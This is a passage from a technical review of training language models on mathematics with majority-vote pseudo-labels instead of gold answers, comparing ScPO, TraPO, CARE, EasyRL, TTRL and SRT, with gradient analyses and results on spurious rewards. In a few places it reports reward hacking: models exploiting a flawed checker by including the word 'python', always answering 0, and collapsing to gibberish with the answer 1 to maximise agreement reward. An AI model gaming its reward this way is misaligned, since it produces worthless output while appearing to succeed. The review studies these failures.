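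The lack of gold answers can't be the whole explanation, because the run with gold answers also gained greedy accuracy in the second iteration, while its voting accuracy fell slightly on GSM8K and stayed the same on MATH. Preference training may make a model's output less varied, whatever the source of the pairs. But voting accuracy can still improve. On Llama-3.1, the second iteration of ScPO raised it by 3.2 points on GSM8K and 2.4 on MATH.

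A third iteration on Llama-3 added only 0.3 points of greedy accuracy on GSM8K and 0.04 on MATH, so Prasad and colleagues stopped at two. The third iteration had 8,700 pairs on GSM8K, more than either of the first two, so a shortage of data does not explain the small gain there. When they built the pairs from the test questions instead, still without gold answers, the third iteration added 1.4 points on GSM8K and 0.3 on MATH. Training on the test questions may help someone who needs answers to a fixed set of questions, but it makes the test score a poor guide to performance on new ones.

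### Writing new problems to replace the unusable ones

Each benchmark had about 6,700 training questions, but many gave no usable pair. The table shows how many problems each run used, in thousands, with training-set questions first and model-written ones second.

| | GSM8K, iteration 1 | GSM8K, iteration 2 | MATH, iteration 1 | MATH, iteration 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ScPO | 5.3 + 0 | 1.4 + 5.1 | 0.6 + 1.2 | 1.2 + 2.5 |
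| Gold answers | 4.4 + 0 | 5.7 + 0 | 2.7 + 0 | 3.0 + 0 |
| Gold answers and generated problems | 4.4 + 1.9 | 5.7 + 4.5 | 2.7 + 1.2 | 3.0 + 2.2 |

The starting model was too weak to answer consistently on MATH. Prasad and colleagues say that only about a quarter of the problems had a clear majority answer, and the first iteration used even fewer, about 600 of the 6,700. On GSM8K, the model had become so consistent by the second iteration that there was often no minority answer to reject, even after eight extra samples at temperature 1.2. The vote threshold had also risen from four to six.

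New problems made up the difference. Prasad and colleagues showed Llama-3 8B Instruct four training questions and asked for one solvable problem of similar difficulty. The model in training then tried to solve it eight times, and the researchers discarded the problem if no answer reached the vote threshold. This removes many faulty problems, though not those the model misreads the same way every time.

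The prompt needs example questions but no answers. However, the instruction-tuned model wrote the new problems. The team had avoided training that model because it may have seen gold data, so the problems may carry some outside information. The problem-writing model also stayed fixed, whereas R-Zero trains its problem writer alongside the solver.

Generated questions are a useful but imperfect substitute for real ones. Huang and colleagues had PaLM-540B write new questions based on 10 from GSM8K, then trained the model on them with LMSI. Accuracy with one solution rose from 56.5% to 66.2%, a little over half the gain from training on the full set of real questions.

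ScPO may be limited by the variety of the problems it generates. Yu, Mou and colleagues (2026), in *Toward LLM Self-Play Under Data Scarcity*, had models write general instructions and estimated how many distinct kinds each set contained. Without examples, the most varied model produced the equivalent of 12 kinds. The pool of examples had 20. Prompting with a few examples from the pool brought the variety close to that level, and using the whole pool as a guide raised it to 29. If the same holds for mathematics problems, ScPO's method should produce problems only about as varied as its training set.

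A higher vote threshold yields fewer but better pairs. Prasad and colleagues tested four thresholds in the first iteration on MATH. The third column gives the accuracy of the preferred solutions minus that of the rejected ones.

| Votes needed, out of 8 | Pairs | Accuracy difference within pairs | Greedy accuracy after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6,700 | 18 points | 15.44% |
| 3 | 2,400 | 44 points | 16.34% |
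| 4 | 1,800 | 57 points | 17.36% |
| 6 | 700 | 68 points | 14.76% |

The strictest setting produced the cleanest pairs but hardly improved on the starting model's 14.46%. Generating more problems could make a strict threshold practical, but Prasad and colleagues didn't test this.

The clearest evidence that generated problems help comes from adding them to a run that already has gold answers. This mixed version of ScPO uses gold answers for the training questions and votes for the generated ones. It reached 66.64% on GSM8K after two iterations, 2.4 points more than with gold answers alone. On MATH, it was 1.2 points ahead after the first iteration but only 0.2 after the second. With Llama-3.1, the final gains were 3.0 points on GSM8K and 1.5 on MATH. The mixed runs also trained on more pairs, which may account for part of the difference.

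### A few gold answers and many unlabelled problems

Someone building a new dataset is more likely to have the opposite mix, with gold answers to a small share of the problems. The simplest approach is to use gold answers where they exist and votes elsewhere. Yang, Zhu and colleagues (2025) tried this in *TraPO* with a version of GRPO on Qwen2.5-Math-7B. The table gives average accuracy on mathematics benchmarks.

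| Training problems | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| 45,000 with votes | 38.2% |
| 1,000 with gold answers | 39.4% |
| 1,000 with gold answers, 3,000 with votes | 39.2% |
| 1,000 with gold answers, 3,000 filtered by TraPO | 42.6% |
| 4,000 with gold answers | 43.1% |
| 4,000 with gold answers, 12,000 filtered by TraPO | 45.6% |
| 45,000 with gold answers | 45.5% |

Training on 1,000 problems with gold answers worked better than training on 45,000 with majority votes, and adding 3,000 voted problems to the 1,000 didn't help. TraPO did better with the same problems by using the labelled ones to decide which votes to trust. After each pass through the data, it records the share of correct samples on each labelled problem and the vote share of the majority answer on each unlabelled one. The model trains only on the labelled problems for the first eight passes. TraPO then adds the unlabelled problems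 whose vote shares have changed over time most like the average success rate on the labelled ones.

It measures this with cosine similarity, which compares the shapes of two curves regardless of height. A vote share that rises from 0.1 to 0.4 therefore matches a success rate that rises from 0.2 to 0.8. The method seems to pick out good pseudo-labels, since accuracy was over 40 points higher on the most similar tenth of problems than on the least similar tenth.

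TraPO's tie with training on the full set of 45,000 gold answers is less impressive than it looks. Training on 4,000 gold answers alone came within 2.4 points of the full-set run. The full-set run also covered 11 times as many problems in only a little over twice the training time, so the model practised each problem much less. Yang and colleagues themselves suggest that more passes over a small set can beat fewer passes over a large one.

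Choosing which problems to label can also make a large difference. Wang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *When Self-Belief Misleads*, gave each method gold answers to 20% of a set of competition problems and compared their average accuracy on six mathematics benchmarks.

| | Qwen3-1.7B | Qwen3-4B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Votes only | 23.2% | 32.0% | 36.5% |
| Gold answers to a random 20%, votes on the rest | 22.9% | 32.2% | 35.5% |
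| Gold answers to 20% chosen by CARE | 25.7% | 37.1% | 43.6% |
| Gold answers to every problem | 26.7% | 41.1% | 44.6% |

Adding gold answers for a random subset of problems made almost no difference and didn't prevent collapse. Training on that subset alone worked better than also training on the other problems with majority-vote pseudo-labels, because the wrong pseudo-labels hurt more than the correct ones helped.

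Their own method, CARE, is based on how much a gold answer would change the training signal. Let $A$ be the list of GRPO advantages for a problem's samples when the gold answer sets the rewards, and $\tilde A$ the list when the majority answer does. The value of labelling the problem is the distance between them:

$$d=\lVert A-\tilde A\rVert_2.$$

On problem A, the majority answer is correct, so $d=0$ and a gold answer would change nothing. On problem B, $d$ is about 5.3, close to the maximum of 5.7 for eight samples, because the vote rewards five wrong solutions and penalizes both correct ones. If the majority is wrong and no sample is correct, $d$ is only 2.8, and a gold answer would remove a misleading signal without providing a useful one.

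Computing $d$ requires the gold answer, so CARE trains two small classifiers to predict it from features such as the spread of answers, solution lengths and the model's internal activations. The first estimates whether the majority answer is correct. CARE keeps the pseudo-labels rated most reliable and gives less weight to the doubtful ones among them. The second classifier selects the remaining problems with the highest expected $d$ for labelling, and CARE drops the rest.

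Dropping problems appears to matter as much as choosing the right ones to label. One baseline used the true values of $d$ to choose which problems to label but kept the voted answers for all the others. It reached 39.5% on the 8B model, about four points less than CARE. On the 1.7B model, CARE used gold answers for 40% of the problems and matched the result of labelling them all.

Other methods replace the vote with a learned judge. *Scaling LLM Reasoning from Minimal Labels* (2026) trains a small classifier on a few labelled examples to recognize valid reasoning, and reports accuracy comparable to that achieved with 10 to 15 times as many labels. *MemReward* (2026) links questions, reasoning and answers in a graph to estimate rewards for unlabelled solutions. With gold answers to 20% of the questions, it comes close to the performance of full labelling on 13 benchmarks.

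*Reinforcement Learning-based Semi-supervised Knowledge Distillation with LLM-as-a-Judge* (Shen, Tu and Wang, 2026) uses another language model to score the reasoning. With a strong judge and enough unlabelled problems, these scores worked better as rewards than gold answers or pseudo-labels. The judge adds information that the model being trained may not have, which a vote can't do.

### EasyRL: from easy labelled problems to hard unlabelled ones

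Gold answers to easy problems are cheaper to produce than gold answers to hard ones. Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Easy Samples Are All You Need*, therefore combined 2,000 easy mathematics problems that had gold answers with 18,000 harder ones that didn't. Their method, EasyRL, first trains the model on the easy problems with GRPO. It then repeats these steps:

1. Solve each remaining hard problem twice.
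2. If the two answers agree, use the shared answer as the pseudo-label.
3. If they disagree, show the model both answers and ask it to pick the correct one or solve the problem again. Keep the 30% of these problems with the least uncertain answers, and leave the rest for the next iteration.
4. Train with GRPO on the easy problems and the newly labelled hard ones.

EasyRL raised the average score of Qwen2.5-Math-7B on five mathematics benchmarks from 38.5% before any training to 45.3% after the first iteration and 50.6% after the third. Training with gold answers to all 20,000 problems gave 49.5%, and training with gold answers to only the 2,000 easy ones gave 43.3%. Llama-3.2-3B benefited much less from EasyRL, scoring 24.9% compared with 23.6% after training on the easy problems alone.

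The 7B result depends heavily on two small benchmarks, AIME 2024 with 30 problems and AMC 2023 with 40. Yu and colleagues tested each model once with greedy decoding, so one more correct answer on AIME raises the AIME score by 3.3 points. The average rose by 4.0 points in the third iteration, and six more correct answers on AIME and AMC account for 3.7 of those points. The results for different amounts of labelled data are similarly erratic, at 47.4% with 1% labelled, 50.6% with 10% and 48.5% with 20%.

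They ran two more iterations on the 1.5B model. The second row of this table shows the average score on the three larger benchmarks, and the third shows the number of problems solved on the two small ones.

| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, iteration | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average of all five benchmarks | 37.1% | 38.6% | 40.3% | 40.4% | 39.5% |
| Average of MATH, Minerva and OlympiadBench | 43.2% | 44.3% | 44.5% | 46.5% | 46.7% |
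| AIME and AMC problems solved, out of 70 | 22 | 23 | 26 | 24 | 22 |

The overall average stalled after the third iteration. Two overlapping teams (Yu and colleagues; Yu, Mou and colleagues) attribute this to wrong pseudo-labels accumulating. But the average on the three larger benchmarks rose by two points in the fourth iteration and levelled off only in the fifth. The apparent decline at the end comes from a few AIME and AMC problems.

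The pseudo-labels got much worse because each iteration uses up the problems that are easiest to label. Among the hard problems, about 32% of the 1.5B model's pseudo-labels were correct in the first iteration. By the third, only 14% were correct on the problems that remained. Training on these labels still helped, which is surprising. The easy problems with gold answers stayed in the training set throughout, which may have limited the damage. Qwen2.5-Math models also improve with very weak rewards, as they did in the experiments with a single training problem, so these gains don't necessarily mean the model learned from the hard problems.

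## TTRL: majority vote as the reward in reinforcement learning

ScPO and EasyRL label a whole set of problems by vote, train on the result, and only then vote again. In *TTRL*, Zuo, Zhang and colleagues (2025) made the vote part of reinforcement learning, so the current model produces new pseudo-labels at every training step. The method is called test-time reinforcement learning (TTRL) because the model trains on the test questions, without their answers.

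### How TTRL works

For each question in a batch, TTRL does the following:

1. Sample 64 solutions from the current model.
2. Take the most common final answer, $\hat a$, as the pseudo-label.
3. Keep 32 of the 64 solutions for training. Solution $i$, which ends in the answer $a_i$, gets the reward $r_i=\mathbb{1}(a_i=\hat a)$.
4. Update the model with GRPO, and move on to the next batch with the new model.

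TTRL has no vote threshold, so on problem C from the earlier example, which ScPO drops, it would reward whichever answer came first with two votes out of eight.

Zuo and colleagues ran TTRL separately on each benchmark, making 10 passes over MATH-500, 30 over AMC (a set of American competition problems) and 80 over the 30 problems of AIME 2024. The table shows the average accuracy, in per cent, of single solutions before and after training.

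| Model | AIME 2024 | AMC | MATH-500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 7.7 → 15.8 | 28.6 → 48.9 | 32.7 → 73.0 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 12.9 → 40.2 | 35.6 → 68.1 | 46.7 → 83.4 |
| Qwen3-8B, thinking mode off | 26.9 → 46.7 | 57.8 → 69.1 | 82.3 → 89.3 |
| DeepSeek-R1-LLaMA-8B | 51.7 → 69.2 | 81.6 → 88.9 | 89.6 → 90.9 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 4.6 → 10.0 | 23.3 → 32.3 | 48.6 → 63.7 |
| Mistral-Nemo-Instruct | 0.8 → 0.0 | 15.4 → 24.8 | 40.8 → 51.0 |

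TTRL helped much less on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, where Qwen2.5-Math-7B lost 1.4 points and Qwen3-8B gained 4.9. The gains also shrank as the problems got harder. When Zuo and colleagues trained the 1.5B model on each of the five difficulty levels of MATH-500 separately, it gained 45 points on the easiest level and 17 on the hardest. Some runs on AIME failed because of an unsuitable temperature or batch size.

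To compare votes with gold answers, Zuo and colleagues also trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on MATH-500 with the gold answers to the test questions. TTRL's accuracy curve stayed close to the gold run's. TTRL also averaged 65.0% over the three mathematics benchmarks, compared with 62.0% for Oat-Zero, a version of the same model that another team had trained with gold answers to 8,900 other problems. Of these two, however, only the TTRL model had been trained on the test questions.

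Majority-vote training does less well when the training and test questions are different. *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* (Wilson, Huang and Huang, 2026) collects six comparisons of majority-vote and gold-answer training in this setting from other papers. Majority-vote training achieved between 55% and 100% of the gain from gold answers.

### How the model outgrew its own votes

Sharpening alone could make a single solution at most about as accurate as the starting model's majority vote, but TTRL exceeded that limit. On MATH-500, the starting Qwen2.5-Math-7B had a maj@64 of 66.4%. After training, its single solutions were right 83.4% of the time, and its maj@64 was 85.2%.

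Zuo and colleagues call their explanation "Lucky Hit". At the start of training on AIME, only 37% of the pseudo-labels were correct, but 92% of the rewards matched those that gold answers would have given. A wrong pseudo-label still gives the right reward, 0, to every wrong solution with a different answer. The model's wrong answers were so varied that most of them differed from the pseudo-label.

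This explains why wrong labels do limited damage, but not why the model improves. Suppose 10 of 64 solutions share a wrong answer, 4 are correct, and the other 50 are wrong in different ways. The vote selects the shared wrong answer, so 50 solutions (78%) get the right reward, but all 10 with a reward of 1 are wrong. Under GRPO, each of those 10 has an advantage of +2.3, while the correct solutions have −0.4, the same as the other 50. The update on this problem therefore moves the model towards the shared wrong answer.

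Looking at one problem at a time makes the improvement seem harder still to explain. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning*, separate two causes of a wrong vote. One is bad luck in sampling, and the other is that the model really does favour a wrong answer. Take a problem with two possible answers, and let $\rho$ be the probability that a single solution is correct. The chance that a vote of $m$ samples misses the model's favourite answer is at most

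$$e^{-2m(\rho-1/2)^2}.$$

A vote of 65 samples is right at least 99.4% of the time if $\rho=0.7$ and wrong at least 99.4% of the time if $\rho=0.3$. More samples therefore remove the first kind of error, bad luck, but not the second, as in problem B. Wang and colleagues conclude that a model generally can't detect the second kind without outside information. Their method addresses only the first kind, by updating more cautiously when the votes are split. It matched or beat the best existing TTRL method in 24 of 30 tests.

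Training with majority-vote rewards can correct some wrong majority answers, even though the reasoning above implies they should stay wrong. Wilson and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B-Base with these rewards and tested it on the 134 hardest problems in MATH-500. The starting model's majority answer was wrong on 66 of them. After 20 steps, the majority answer was right on 13 of those 66, or 20%, whereas drawing new samples from the unchanged model would have corrected about 7%. Only 3 of the 68 problems with a correct majority went wrong. The model never trained on the test problems, so the improvement must have come from training on other problems.

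### Why wrong votes can cancel out

The explanation from Wilson and colleagues starts from the fact that reinforcement learning doesn't update the model one problem at a time. It adds up the gradients from a whole batch and changes the shared parameters once. If $g_i$ is the gradient from problem $i$, the update from $B$ problems is

$$G=\sum_{i=1}^{B} g_i,\qquad g_i=\sum_j A_{ij}\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y_{ij}\mid x_i),$$

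where $A_{ij}$ is the advantage of solution $j$ to problem $i$. When the majority answer is correct, votes and gold answers give identical rewards, so $g_i$ is the same for both. The two updates differ only because of problems with a wrong majority.

Wilson and colleagues split the vote update into two parts:

$$G_{\text{vote}}=(1-\beta)\,G_{\text{gold}}+E_\perp.$$

The first part points the same way as the gold update. The value $\beta$, called the shrinkage, has much the same effect as a lower learning rate. The second part, $E_\perp$, pushes the model at right angles to the gold update. Its relative size, $R_\perp=\lVert E_\perp\rVert/\lVert G_{\text{gold}}\rVert$, is called the misdirection.

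Whether misdirection matters in a large batch depends on how vectors add. If $B$ vectors have typical length $s$ and average pairwise alignment $\bar\rho$, then

$$\Big\lVert\sum_{i=1}^{B} v_i\Big\rVert^2=B s^2\big(1+(B-1)\bar\rho\big).$$

Vectors with no common direction have $\bar\rho=0$, and the length of their sum grows only as $\sqrt B$. Even a slight common direction eventually makes the length grow in proportion to $B$. For 256 vectors of length 1, the sum has length 16 if $\bar\rho=0$ and 41 if $\bar\rho=0.022$, roughly the value Wilson and colleagues measured for gold gradients.

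Now let a fraction $\varepsilon$ of the problems have a wrong majority. Let $s_e$ and $\rho_e$ be the typical length and alignment of the sideways errors on those problems, and $s_g$ and $\rho_g$ the same quantities for the gold gradients. Applying the formula to both sums gives

$$R_\perp^2=\frac{\varepsilon\,s_e^2\,\big[1+\rho_e(\varepsilon B-1)\big]}{s_g^2\,\big[1+\rho_g(B-1)\big]}.$$

When the errors share no direction, misdirection shrinks towards zero as the batch grows. If they do share one, it can't fall below

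$$\varepsilon\,\frac{s_e}{s_g}\sqrt{\frac{\rho_e}{\rho_g}}.$$

This floor exists only if $\rho_e$ is above zero, and its height depends on the error rate. The table gives $R_\perp$ for $\rho_g=0.02$ and errors equal in length to the gold gradients.

| Wrong majorities | Alignment of the errors | Misdirection, 256 problems | Misdirection, 25,600 problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 0 | 0.22 | 0.02 |
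| 60% | 0 | 0.31 | 0.03 |
| 30% | 0.02 | 0.35 | 0.30 |

With a large enough batch, doubling the number of wrong labels hardly matters, but correlation among the errors does. The formula doesn't account for shrinkage. If errors point against the gold update, $\beta$ rises, and a larger batch doesn't help.

### Measuring the two updates

Wilson and colleagues tested this on five models. For every solution, they stored a compressed copy of the gradient of its log-probability. A reward only changes the weight on each solution's gradient, so they could compute the update for any reward from the same solutions.

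Two updates from different problems are never parallel, even if both use gold answers, because most of each gradient is specific to its problem. Wilson and colleagues therefore split the problems into two halves, $\mathcal A$ and $\mathcal B$, and measured three cosines (1 means the same direction, 0 means unrelated):

$$X=\cos(G^{\mathcal A}_{\text{vote}},G^{\mathcal B}_{\text{gold}}),\quad Y=\cos(G^{\mathcal A}_{\text{gold}},G^{\mathcal B}_{\text{gold}}),\quad Z=\cos(G^{\mathcal A}_{\text{vote}},G^{\mathcal B}_{\text{vote}}).$$

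The ratio $c_\infty=X/\sqrt{YZ}$ estimates the cosine that the vote and gold updates would have in an unlimited batch, correcting for the noise from a limited number of problems. The estimate can be slightly above 1 by chance.

| Model | Gold against gold | Vote against gold | Corrected cosine (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Base | 0.606 | 0.600 | 0.999 (0.965–1.043) |
| Qwen3-1.7B-Base | 0.842 | 0.834 | 0.998 (0.988–1.006) |
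| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.799 | 0.818 | 1.010 (0.968–1.021) |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 0.371 | 0.360 | 0.997 (0.921–1.072) |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 0.438 | 0.399 | 1.013 (0.940–1.073) |

On all five models, the vote update points in the same direction as the gold update, within the precision of the data. The estimate is most precise for Qwen3-1.7B. The intervals for the Llama models are wide enough to include a difference of several per cent.

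On Qwen3-4B-Base, the gradients also behave as the theory requires. Gold gradients had an average pairwise cosine of 0.022 where the majority was right and 0.007 where it was wrong. The errors there had an average pairwise cosine of 0.0002, no higher than random rewards produced. As the batch grew, the sum of the errors kept growing roughly as the square root of the batch size, while the sum of the gold gradients grew with an exponent that rose from 0.58 to 0.87.

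A wrong label also has little effect on its own problem. In batches of 64 to 128 problems, a problem's own gradient caused less than 1% of the change in the model's output on that problem. In the first batch for Qwen3-4B-Base, 76 problems had a wrong majority answer but some correct solutions. Judging by the gradients, the update based on majority votes still made correct answers more likely on 82% of these problems, because the rest of the batch outweighed the wrong label.

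These comparisons leave out problems where every solution is right or every solution is wrong, because gold answers produce no gradient on them. That removed 92 of the 256 problems in the Qwen3-4B batch. But votes often produce a gradient on such problems, as on problem C. When these problems were included, the corrected cosine was still about 1 (0.985), but misdirection rose from 0.43 to 0.75. So votes add more noise to a real batch than the main comparison suggests, even if that noise has no consistent direction.

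### Random errors and shared errors

Wilson and colleagues corrupted the gold rewards for Qwen3-1.7B-Base in two ways to separate the effects of the number of errors and their pattern. In one version, they flipped a share of the rewards at random. In the other, they flipped the same share by marking the longest correct solutions wrong and the shortest wrong solutions correct.

| Reward | Share of rewards that are wrong | Corrected cosine with the gold update |
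|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | 7.5% | 0.997 |
| 20% flipped at random | 20.4% | 1.011 |
| 20% flipped by length | 20.4% | 0.287 |
| 30% flipped at random | 30.8% | 1.036 |
| 30% flipped by length | 31.4% | −0.129 |

With the length rule, every problem pushes the model towards shorter solutions, so the errors add up. At 30%, the update points slightly away from the gold one. Random flips have no such pattern. If each reward flips with probability $\varepsilon$, the expected update is

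$$\mathbb{E}[G]=(1-2\varepsilon)\,G_{\text{gold}},$$

so 20% of flips leave an update 60% as large, in the same direction. At 50% nothing is left.

Several other rewards fell slightly short of 1, including a learned reward model (0.982) and a vote weighted by the model's confidence (0.975). Both favour a certain kind of solution on every problem. But alignment between errors doesn't by itself predict how much harm they do. The reward model's errors were more aligned with each other than those of the length rule, yet its update was almost parallel to the gold one. Presumably the direction its errors shared lay mostly along the gold update, where it does no harm.

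Evidence from full training runs mostly fits this account. Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*, reviewed 58 studies of faulty rewards and concluded that the structure of the errors matters more than their rate. In one study, Qwen2.5-7B reached 72.0% on MATH-500 with the rewards reversed on 40% of questions, compared with 75.9% with error-free rewards. In another, a checker that wrongly accepted any solution containing the word "python" cut accuracy from 85.6% to 0.6%, because the model could earn the reward on every problem by including that word.

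Random errors can still make training collapse, as they did for Llama-3.1-8B when the rewards were reversed on 30% of questions. The formula predicts only slower learning in this case, but a particular run can become unstable even when the average direction is correct.

The dangerous case for majority voting is therefore a mistake that the model makes on many problems, such as a common misconception. Training can also create such a mistake. Rahman and colleagues found that a model late in a long run had learned to answer 0 to every question.

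### Where votes fall behind gold answers

Training with votes and training with gold answers led to different results, even though both moved the model in the same direction at each step. Wilson and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B-Base once each way, using the same 256 problems at each step. The table shows the results on MATH-500 after 20 steps.

| | Votes | Gold answers |
|---|---|---|
| Gain in single-solution accuracy | 23.7 points | 26.2 points |
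| maj@64, from 0.747 at the start | 0.772 | 0.845 |

Training on majority votes produced 90% of the gain in single-solution accuracy but only about a quarter of the gain in maj@64. The model therefore improved beyond its initial votes, but it mostly learned to give its most common answer more consistently. ScPO showed a similar pattern on Llama-3.1 8B, where the model trained on gold answers had a larger lead with voting than with single solutions.

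The cause of the gap is unclear. The errors at each step are too small to explain it, because misdirection had fallen to 0.24 by step 20, when the vote update delivered 98% of the gold component. Doubling the batch to 512 problems did not close the gap either, at least after 10 steps. One possible cause is that errors build up from step to step. The vote errors at different steps had an average cosine of 0.03, far below the 0.40 for gold gradients but above the 0.001 for random rewards. Over the nine steps that Wilson and colleagues measured, the total error grew slightly faster than a random walk. This small effect could become important in a longer run.

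The experiment showed why it helps to vote again at every step. At step 20, Wilson and colleagues replaced the current model's votes with the starting model's. The old votes were nearly as accurate (the majority was correct on 33% of problems, compared with 35%), but they provided only 63% of the gold component. This would put methods such as LMSI, which label the whole dataset once, at a disadvantage.

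Wilson and colleagues caution that their training runs lasted only 26 steps on one model, with two runs for each reward, and that the model's output became rapidly more random after step 15. They also note that the cosines describe raw gradients, whereas the optimizer rescales each parameter's gradient before applying it.

The theory also fits Wilson and colleagues' experiment better than it fits TTRL. Their 26 steps used less than a quarter of a pool of 29,000 problems, so each batch brought new problems and new errors. TTRL went through the same 30 AIME problems 80 times. Wilson and colleagues estimate that a batch needs 37 to 66 problems before the shared part of the gold gradient outweighs the rest, so even a batch of all 30 would be too small. They also expect votes to fail when a model returns to the same problems until the errors accumulate. Their explanation is convincing for large,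 varied training sets, but TTRL's gains on AIME may need a different one.

### Gains from meaningless rewards

Much of the evidence for majority-vote training comes from Qwen models, which can improve even when the reward has nothing to do with correctness. *Spurious Rewards* (Shao, Li et al., 2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with GRPO on five rewards. The model scored 49.4% on MATH-500 before training.

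| Reward of 1 for | Gain on MATH-500 |
|---|---|
| Matching the gold answer | 29.1 points |
| Matching the starting model's majority answer | 27.1 points |
| Matching an answer known to be wrong | 24.1 points |
| Winning a coin flip | 21.4 points |
| Putting any answer in the required box | 13.8 points |

On this model, assigning rewards by coin flip gave nearly four-fifths of the gain from majority voting. Llama and OLMo models mostly gained little or got worse with random or wrong rewards. Shao and colleagues also ran TTRL on ten models and found that it worked consistently on Qwen but, with few exceptions, not on other families. This conflicts with the gains Zuo and colleagues reported for Llama, Mistral and DeepSeek models, and it is unclear why.

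The gains from random rewards have at least three compatible explanations. One is that the reported starting scores were too low. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu found that most of seven popular reinforcement learning papers reported much lower starting scores than standard evaluations of the same models. Some of the trained models scored worse than their own starting models did when measured correctly. The model may simply be learning to finish its answer in the expected format.

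TTRL's results show signs of this. Before training, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B solved 25.9% of the easiest MATH-500 problems but 36.3% of the problems two levels harder, which is hard to explain by mathematical ability. Its solutions to the easiest problems averaged 2,339 tokens, with a limit of 3,072, so many were probably cut off. After training, they averaged 624 tokens. The 7B model's starting maj@64 of 66.4% may be too low for similar reasons, which would explain part of the puzzle.

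A second explanation is that training brings out useful habits the model learned in pretraining. Qwen2.5-Math-7B often reasons by writing Python code, although it can't run the code. Shao and colleagues found that its solutions were right 60.9% of the time with code and 28.0% without. They also found that training raised the share of solutions with code from 65% to around 90% or more, even with meaningless rewards. A later version of *Spurious Rewards* attributes this increase to GRPO's clipping rule.

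Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning or Memorization?*, explain the effect with an example. Suppose a token has a probability of 0.85, and the rule stops rewards from raising or lowering it by more than 20% in one update. The lower limit is 0.68, but the upper limit is 1.02, which no probability can reach. Random rewards push the probability up and down equally often, but downward pushes stop counting once it falls below 0.68, while upward pushes always count. On average, tokens that were already likely therefore become more likely.

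The third explanation is contamination, meaning that the test problems were in the pretraining data. Wu and colleagues gave models the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem. Qwen2.5-Math-7B completed 54.6% of the problems word for word, compared with 3.8% for Llama-3.1-8B. Qwen completed none of the problems in LiveMathBench, a newer set. The researchers then trained Qwen on newly generated arithmetic problems that it couldn't have seen. Correct rewards led to steady improvement, while random ones made training unstable and brought no reliable gain. The comparison isn't quite even, because the correct reward gave partial credit for close answers, so it carried more information than a right-or-wrong reward.

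Contamination can't be the full explanation either. In *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026), a checkpoint of OLMo-2 rose from 20.5% to as much as 68.5% on held-out problems after training with random rewards. The training "questions" were strings of random tokens after an instruction to solve a mathematics problem, so they contained nothing to remember. However, according to *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025), another team found that random rewards don't consistently help and can make a model worse.

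The effect of rewarding wrong answers is also disputed. *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) argues that the 24-point gain came mainly from supposedly wrong labels that were right. Gupta and Joshi report that 16.4% of the labels built for the paper from a model's supposedly wrong answers were correct. With only truly wrong labels, accuracy on MATH-500 was 9 points lower.

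None of this undermines the gradient comparison by Wilson and colleagues. A random reward has no direction on average, so it can't produce a corrected cosine near 1, and the result also held on two Llama models. Their training runs are more open to doubt because they used a Qwen3 model and MATH-500, and *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) found the same signs of contamination in Qwen3-8B as in Qwen2.5-Math-7B. Wilson and colleagues checked that their training problems barely overlapped with MATH-500, but they couldn't check the model's pretraining data, so the model may have memorized some of the 13 corrected answers.

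The best evidence that votes carry information comes from models that don't benefit from random rewards. Three of the six comparisons that Wilson and colleagues collected used Llama or DeepSeek models. Training on gold answers raised these models' accuracy by 4.2, 6.3 and 4.5 points, and training on votes raised it by 2.9, 5.8 and 3.4 points. These gains are far smaller than those on Qwen, but votes still produced 69% to 92% of the gain from gold answers.

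## What happens to majority-vote training with more problems and more steps

Zuo and colleagues ran TTRL on small sets of test questions, so their results don't show whether majority-vote training keeps working on a large training set. Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025) tested this at about the same time in *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, using a nearly identical method, Self-Rewarded Training (SRT).

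### SRT: early gains, then collapse

At every step, SRT samples 32 solutions to each of 16 problems and rewards them by majority vote, as TTRL does. It updates the model with RLOO, a relative of GRPO that compares each reward with the average of the others in its group but doesn't divide by the standard deviation.

Shafayat and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on three sets of competition problems and tested it on AIME 2024, AIME 2025 and AMC.

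| Training set | Problems | Steps per pass | SRT compared with gold answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME, 1983–2023 | 919 | 57 | About the same peak accuracy |
| MATH | 12,000 | 750 | About the same peak accuracy, then collapse after more than two passes |
| DAPO | 17,398 | 1,087 | Peak after 400–600 steps at 75% of the gold run's final accuracy, then collapse |

On all three sets, peak accuracy was about double the starting model's. Some of the gain probably comes from better formatting, since the same model also improves a lot when trained on random rewards.

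When accuracy on DAPO started to fall, the reward jumped towards its maximum and the model moved sharply away from its starting point. By step 1,200 it answered every problem with a string of incoherent tokens followed by the final answer 1. SRT rewards only agreement, so a model that always gives the same answer earns full reward on every problem.

One pass over DAPO takes 1,087 steps, so accuracy peaked before the model had seen any problem twice. Repeating problems therefore can't have caused the decline. Qwen3-14B-Base also collapsed on DAPO and stayed stable on MATH, with mixed results on AIME.

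### Three ways to avoid or delay the collapse

The simplest remedy is to stop training before accuracy falls. Shafayat and colleagues held out 1% of DAPO, about 174 problems with gold answers, and stopped when accuracy on these problems peaked. Accuracy on the other test sets peaked at nearly the same step. This method requires some gold answers, but far fewer than training on gold answers would.

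The second remedy is to vote only once. The starting model labels the whole dataset, and training uses those labels throughout. The model can't earn full reward by always giving the same answer, because the labels don't change to match it. Training was much more stable and reached accuracy comparable to SRT's. Wilson and colleagues found that old votes give a weaker signal, but the extra stability may matter more over hundreds of steps.

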